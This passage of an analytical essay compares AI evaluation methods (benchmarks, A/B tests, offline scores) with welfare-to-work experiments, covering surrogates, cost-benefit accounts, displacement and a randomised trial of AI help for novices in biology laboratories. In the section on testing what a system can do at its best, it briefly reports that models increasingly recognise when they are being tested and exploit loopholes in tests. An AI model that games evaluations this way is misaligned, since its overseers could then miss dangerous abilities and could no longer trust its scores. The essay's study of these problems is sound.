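IDinsight also suggests using surrogates, early measures that stand in for the final outcome, when that outcome takes too long to observe. The team would use its first full trial to find early measures that correlate with the final outcome, such as how often pupils use the tutor, and rely on them in later A/B tests. But the correlation may arise because keen pupils both use the tutor more and score higher anyway. A single trial also gives only one pair of effects, one on the early measure and one on the final outcome, which cannot show how reliably effects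 on the first predict effects on the second.

Schultzberg's simulations suggest how many pairs a company would need. The rule was meant to ensure that at most 5 per cent of changes released without an A/B test would fail to help. With records of 100 past changes, it missed this target in 20 per cent of simulated cases, and with records of 400, it missed in 6 per cent. A large technology company may have 400 A/B tests on file, but a charity with one tutoring app does not.

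Replacing the model may also break the link that past tests established between offline scores and live results. Schultzberg simulated a company whose offline score predicted live results well for small changes to the AI's instructions (R² = 0.72) but hardly at all for a change of model (0.02). When the company pooled its records of both kinds of change, its rule released 9.8 per cent of the new models without an A/B test. Of those, 10.6 per cent failed to help, twice the target. A rule based only on past model changes would have sent them all to an A/B test. So offline scores may save the most time on small changes and the least on new models, which are the subject of the objection.

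A company that stops testing the changes it releases stops learning whether its score still predicts what helps users. In another simulation, developers began raising the score in ways that did not help users. The share of releases that failed to help rose to 31 per cent, against a promised limit of 10 per cent, and the company's remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 per cent of cases. When the company also ran A/B tests on a random 40 per cent of the changes it would otherwise have released untested, it detected the problem in 96 per cent of cases. The extra tests need not delay releases, because the company can give the new version to most users while a small group keeps the old one.

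## Where the comparison fails

Most of these methods come from the study of social programmes, and they apply to AI only to the extent that the two subjects are alike. One difference is that the money San Diego's mothers lost went to somebody else.

### Who lost and who gained

When a mother's grant fell by $100, the government spent $100 less. Economists call such a payment a *transfer*, because it moves money between people without using anything up. *A Synthesis of Random Assignment Benefit-Cost Studies of Welfare-to-Work Programs* (Greenberg, Deitch and Hamilton, 2010) compares the costs and benefits of 28 programmes that MDRC evaluated, separately for participants, the government and society as a whole.

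| | Participants | Government | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher earnings and fringe benefits | Gain | No effect | Gain |
| Higher taxes | Loss | Gain | Cancels |
| Lower welfare, Food Stamps and Medicaid | Loss | Gain | Cancels |
| Lower cost of administering benefits | No effect | Gain | Gain |
| Cost of running the programme | No effect | Loss | Loss |

(Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes.)

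Society here means participants and the government added together, so the transfers drop out:

society's gain = extra earnings + administrative savings − cost of running the programme

Where a programme required unpaid work, society also gained the value of what participants produced. The next table gives results per person over five years, in 2006 dollars.

| Programme | Participants | Government | Society |
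|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside GAIN | +$2,651 | +$4,096 | +$6,221 |
| San Diego SWIM | +$234 | +$2,266 | +$2,549 |
| Portland | −$745 | +$6,337 | +$5,169 |
| Grand Rapids, job search first | −$2,729 | +$3,521 | +$654 |
| Alameda GAIN | +$1,521 | −$4,260 | −$2,935 |
| Los Angeles GAIN | −$2,178 | −$4,803 | −$7,042 |
| Minnesota MFIP, incentives only | +$10,141 | −$10,958 | −$815 |

(The first two columns do not add up exactly to the third, mainly because employers' payroll taxes count as a gain to the government but not to society.)

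In Riverside GAIN, participants gained $7,526 from employment and lost $4,997 in benefits. The government gained $6,447 from higher taxes and lower spending on benefits, and spent $2,229 more on services than it did for the control group, so participants and the government both came out ahead. San Diego's families gained almost nothing, but the government gained over $2,000 per person, so the programme was worthwhile for society as a whole. Los Angeles Jobs-First GAIN saved the government an estimated $2.29 for every dollar it cost, according to Social Programs That Work, an evidence-review website.

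Portland's result is more surprising, because its programme had the largest income gain in the national evaluation, yet its participants lost money in these accounts. The accounts include Medicaid, which the income figures left out, and that probably explains much of the difference.

Taxpayers did not always save money overall when families lost it. Los Angeles GAIN, an earlier programme for long-term recipients, cost about $8,100 per person to run and brought the government only $3,300 in taxes and lower benefits. Education Week (1994) reported that better access to vocational training and college in Alameda raised earnings by a large amount, but by less than the investment. Society lost money in 13 of the 29 sets of accounts (Canada's SSP has two), including all six programmes that put education first.

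The totals for society also treat a dollar lost by a poor mother as equal to a dollar gained by the government. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this is doubtful, since most taxpayers are richer than she is, so they give more weight to the separate results for participants and the government. In Grand Rapids, society's gain of $654 becomes a loss if a participant's dollar counts for more than about $1.24 of the government's money.

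The time an engineer spends checking AI-written code is a loss to society, like the cost of running a welfare-to-work programme. When families in the welfare experiments lost benefits, taxpayers saved that money, so in this respect the offset in AI is worse than the one in welfare.

The welfare accounts left out a similar loss, which weakens the contrast. A mother who worked 30 hours a week had 30 fewer hours for her children and herself, and nobody received those hours either. Greenberg and colleagues note that the value of this time could offset a sizeable part of the earnings gain.

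AI also causes transfers. Suppose a client used to pay a freelancer $600 for a design. An AI now produces an equally good one for $100, which just covers the computing, and the client spends an hour worth $50 checking it. Society's gain depends on how the freelancer uses the time this frees.

| | She finds other work worth $400 | She finds no other work |
|---|---|---|
| Client | +$450 | +$450 |
| Freelancer | −$200 | −$600 |
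| Society | +$250 | −$150 |

(The second column gives no value to her free time.)

The client saves the same amount in both cases. A study that measured only this saving would count a transfer from the freelancer as a gain, just as a government that looked only at its own budget would count a family's loss as a gain.

### When the job is the goal

Raising income was never the programmes' only aim. Under the federal rules in the Administration for Children and Families' *Job Opportunities and Basic Skills Training Program* (1992), the purpose of JOBS was to help needy families get the education, training and employment that would "help avoid long-term welfare dependence". Parents were to support their children by "preparing for, accepting, and retaining employment". The list of aims does not mention higher income. The law that replaced AFDC, in the Social Security Administration's *Block Grants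 to States for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families*, likewise aims to end parents' dependence on benefits by promoting "job preparation, work, and marriage", though it also provides for assistance to needy families.

For a legislator who shared these aims, a job was a final outcome, not a stand-in for income. Greenberg and colleagues accept that work may have value in itself, both to the mothers and to taxpayers who prefer that they work. But they count a taxpayer's preference as an extra benefit only if he would pay more for it than he saves in taxes.

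The accounts show how strongly a mother would have to prefer earnings to benefits to be no worse off. In Grand Rapids, participants gained $2,572 from employment and lost $5,301 in benefits, so a dollar of earnings would have had to be worth more than two dollars of benefits to them. The equivalent figure was about $1.36 in Riverside's later job-search programme and no more than $1 in San Diego.

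These are averages, and the people who gained earnings were not always the people who lost benefits. A mother who lost part of her grant for missing a class and found no job could not take pride in earning wages. For her, the programme reduced dependence on welfare without achieving its other aim of getting her into work.

Someone who values work for its own sake still needs a control group, but she can stop at the impact on employment.

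A completed task can also be an end in itself. When an AI correctly translates a menu for a traveller, she learns what the dishes are, which is what she wanted, but a student of Japanese who gets the same translation for her homework may learn nothing from it. Once a computer has checked a proof, a mathematician knows that the conjecture is true, but she has more work to do if she also wants to understand why.

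In these cases the final outcome is a correct answer to the person's own question. A benchmark measures answers to other questions, so its score is still a surrogate, but far fewer steps separate it from the outcome than separate homework from an exam. If a model scores 90 per cent on translating menus, a traveller who uses it will probably get the right dish, provided that her menu resembles those in the test.

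### An offset in law and an offset in practice

Under the AFDC benefit formula, which Congress wrote into law, a mother lost more of her grant as her earnings rose above the disregard. By contrast, writing instructions for an AI and checking its result take about as long whether it succeeds or fails, so this time offsets a smaller share of the gain as the success rate rises.

The table shows this for the invented one-hour task from the net-time formula, with 20 minutes of instructions and review and no missed errors.

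| Success rate | Minutes of work the AI saves | Minutes of instructions and review | Share of the saving lost | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 21 | 20 | 95% | 1 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 67% | 10 |
| 70% | 42 | 20 | 48% | 22 |
| 95% | 57 | 20 | 35% | 37 |

Under the AFDC formula, a mother lost the same share of any extra earnings, whether $10 or $100, until her grant was gone. A user gains almost nothing from an AI that succeeds at 35 per cent of attempts, but she keeps most of the benefit of any further improvement. The welfare results are therefore too pessimistic a guide to how much users will gain as AI improves.

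However, review time is fixed only for a given task. As AI improves, people give it longer tasks, which usually take longer to check. If a ten-hour task needs ten times as much instruction and review as a one-hour task, the shares in the table stay the same.

The time review takes also varies widely. In OpenAI's GDPval study, review took 27 per cent of the time a professional would need to do the work. In the Remote Labor Index it took less than 1 per cent, though the evaluators had a finished version to compare against. Two offices with the same AI could easily differ by as much, for instance because only one keeps good examples of finished work, so each would have to time its own staff.

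Evaluators had to measure the welfare offset too, since sanctions and closed cases added losses that the formula did not cover.

Both offsets also do the most damage when the gain is small, and a large enough gain can exceed either one, which matters for AI's future. Once a mother earned enough to lose her whole grant, for example, she kept most of each further dollar.

### Descriptions and effects

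The San Diego experiment measured effects on both jobs and income for the same people. A benchmark records only what an AI system did with a set of tasks. Nobody receives a treatment, so there is no control group and no measured effect on people.

The National Research Council's *Evaluating Welfare Reform in an Era of Transition* (2001) makes a similar distinction between monitoring how poor families are doing and evaluating a reform. Only evaluation requires a comparison with what would have happened without the reform. A benchmark score is a form of monitoring, and it can be accurate even if the AI never helps anyone.

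So it is unfair to call a benchmark wrong because a school's exam results did not improve. Given the doctors' descriptions, the chatbots did name a relevant medical condition 95 per cent of the time. It would be a mistake to read that figure as a forecast of what patients would do. People often read scores that way, especially when a company quotes them in an advertisement, and the welfare experiments are a useful warning against it. But the experiments can't show how large the error will be, because a gap between a description of performance and an effect has different causes from a gap between two effects.

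A benchmark is itself a good controlled comparison between models. If two models answer the same questions under the same conditions, a large enough difference in their scores must come from the models.

Sometimes the missing control group hardly matters. Suppose nobody at a rural clinic reads Portuguese, and letters in Portuguese have always gone unread. The share that an AI translates correctly is then close to its effect on how many letters the staff can read. Similarly, the National Research Council says that studies that don't assign people by lottery are more trustworthy when the effect is large, because a given bias is then less likely to change the conclusion. Most office work is different from the letters because someone was already doing it before the AI arrived.

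### What a system can do at its best

Before releasing a model, a company may want to know how much the model could help a determined person cause harm. An average over hurried or careless users would be the wrong measure for this, so the company tries to draw out the model's best performance with careful instructions, extra tools and repeated attempts.

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. A company can't wait to measure the final outcome in this case, because that outcome is the disaster it wants to prevent.

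Averages can also hide the danger. Suppose 1,000 people independently attempt something harmful, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63 per cent

If AI raises each person's chance to two in a thousand, the figure becomes 86 per cent. The average success rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, and a randomised trial would need more than 20,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. The welfare evaluators could rely on averages because the benefits they measured added up across families, but a rare catastrophe has to be judged by its likelihood and the damage it would do.

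Forecasters also have good reason to use scores. Nobody can run a trial of a model that does not exist yet, but a series of scores on comparable tests shows how quickly models have been improving. Such a series also avoids the objection that trials are too slow. But forecasters who use it to predict wages or exam results need separate evidence linking the scores to those outcomes.

### Novices in a laboratory

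One trial has tested whether AI's high scores in biology mean that it can help beginners do practical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks involving skills with both legitimate and harmful uses.

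A lottery gave 77 participants access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 4 | 5 |
| Share | 5.2% | 6.6% |

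The difference could easily be chance. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group got that far. A pooled analysis of the tasks, which the researchers added later, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

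The result was very different for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible. As with the medical chatbots, models working alone often did better than the novices who used them.

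Part of the difference may be that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. People who used AI more heavily did no better than lighter users on the one task where the researchers could check this. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the group without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

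The trial shows that a high score on a biology benchmark is weak evidence that a typical beginner can do the practical work. If a company uses the score as proof of that ability in a safety threshold, it will sometimes add safeguards before the average beginner gains much from the model.

The trial is much weaker evidence that companies could safely wait. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study the tasks outside the sessions. In other ways the trial was easier than real work would be, since it supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate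 tasks. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

A test score might still help rule out danger. If a model cannot answer the questions even with expert prompting, it is unlikely to teach a beginner much. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes the inference less reliable, because dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

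A missing safeguard could also lead to many deaths, which is far worse than the inconvenience an unnecessary one causes some legitimate researchers. A company can therefore reasonably act on a worrying score before anyone has run a trial, even though the same score would be a poor reason to expect higher productivity in an ordinary laboratory.

### People outside the study

Random assignment compares people inside an experiment. If a mother takes a job that another jobless person would otherwise have had, the results include her gain but not the other person's loss. Economists call this *displacement*. It is hard to see in an experiment that covers a small part of the workforce, but it could be large if the government extended the programme to everyone.

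Lise, Seitz and Smith (2003), in *Equilibrium Policy Experiments and the Evaluation of Social Programs*, estimated what would happen if Canada offered SSP's earnings supplement to all welfare recipients. They built a model of the job market in which people choose how hard to look for work and bargain with firms over pay. They set it up using only general labour-market data and control-group records, then compared its predictions with what the programme group had done. The predictions closely matched the rate at which that group left welfare for work over three years.

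The model also passed a second check, a separate experiment in which officials told new welfare recipients that they would qualify for the supplement if they stayed on welfare for a year. This increased the share who stayed by 3.1 percentage points. The model predicted 4.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

The table gives the model's estimates of the net gain from the supplement over five years, in Canadian dollars per 1,000 people in the labour force.

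| | Leaving out effects on the wider job market | Including them |
|---|---|---|
| New Brunswick | +$4.7 million | +$0.5 million |
| British Columbia | +$2.2 million | −$1.1 million |

Several effects reduced the gain. Welfare recipients who looked harder for work competed with other unemployed people, who took slightly longer to find jobs as a result. Some people stayed on welfare long enough to qualify for the supplement. The prospect of the supplement also made welfare a better fallback, so other workers could hold out for higher pay. The minimum wage limited how far firms could cut the pay of supplement recipients. In British Columbia, some firms closed and total output fell.

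A revised version, *Equilibrium Policy Experiments and the Evaluation of Social Programs* (Lise, Seitz and Smith, 2005), covers only British Columbia and finds an even larger reversal, from a gain of about $1.8 million per 1,000 low-skilled people to a loss of about $2 million. By contrast, Greenberg and colleagues estimate that SSP produced a gain to society of $2,251 for each long-term recipient in the experiment, because they leave out displacement.

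The reversal comes from a simulation, not a measured effect. The simulated policy was broader than the real one, which covered only single parents. In the model, workers lose their jobs at a constant rate, but *Evaluating search and matching models using experimental data* (Lise, 2015) found that the experimental data contradict this. The estimates are good evidence that effects on other people could be large enough to change the verdict, but the exact size of those effects is doubtful.

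AI trials can miss displacement in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and a trial gives 50 of them an AI that improves their applications. Ten of the 50 get jobs, twice as many as would have without it. The other 950 applicants compete for the remaining 90 jobs, so their chance falls from 10 to about 9.5 per cent. If the control group is drawn from those 950, the trial will show a gain of about 10.5 percentage points. When everyone has the AI, there are still only 100 jobs, so each applicant's chance returns to 10 per cent.

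A benchmark would miss this too, because it would measure only how well the AI writes applications. Trials can also understate the gains from AI. If AI helps one programmer repair shared software, everyone who uses that software benefits, including programmers in the control group. Researchers can measure some of these effects by assigning whole firms or towns by lottery, but not the ones that spread through a national job market.
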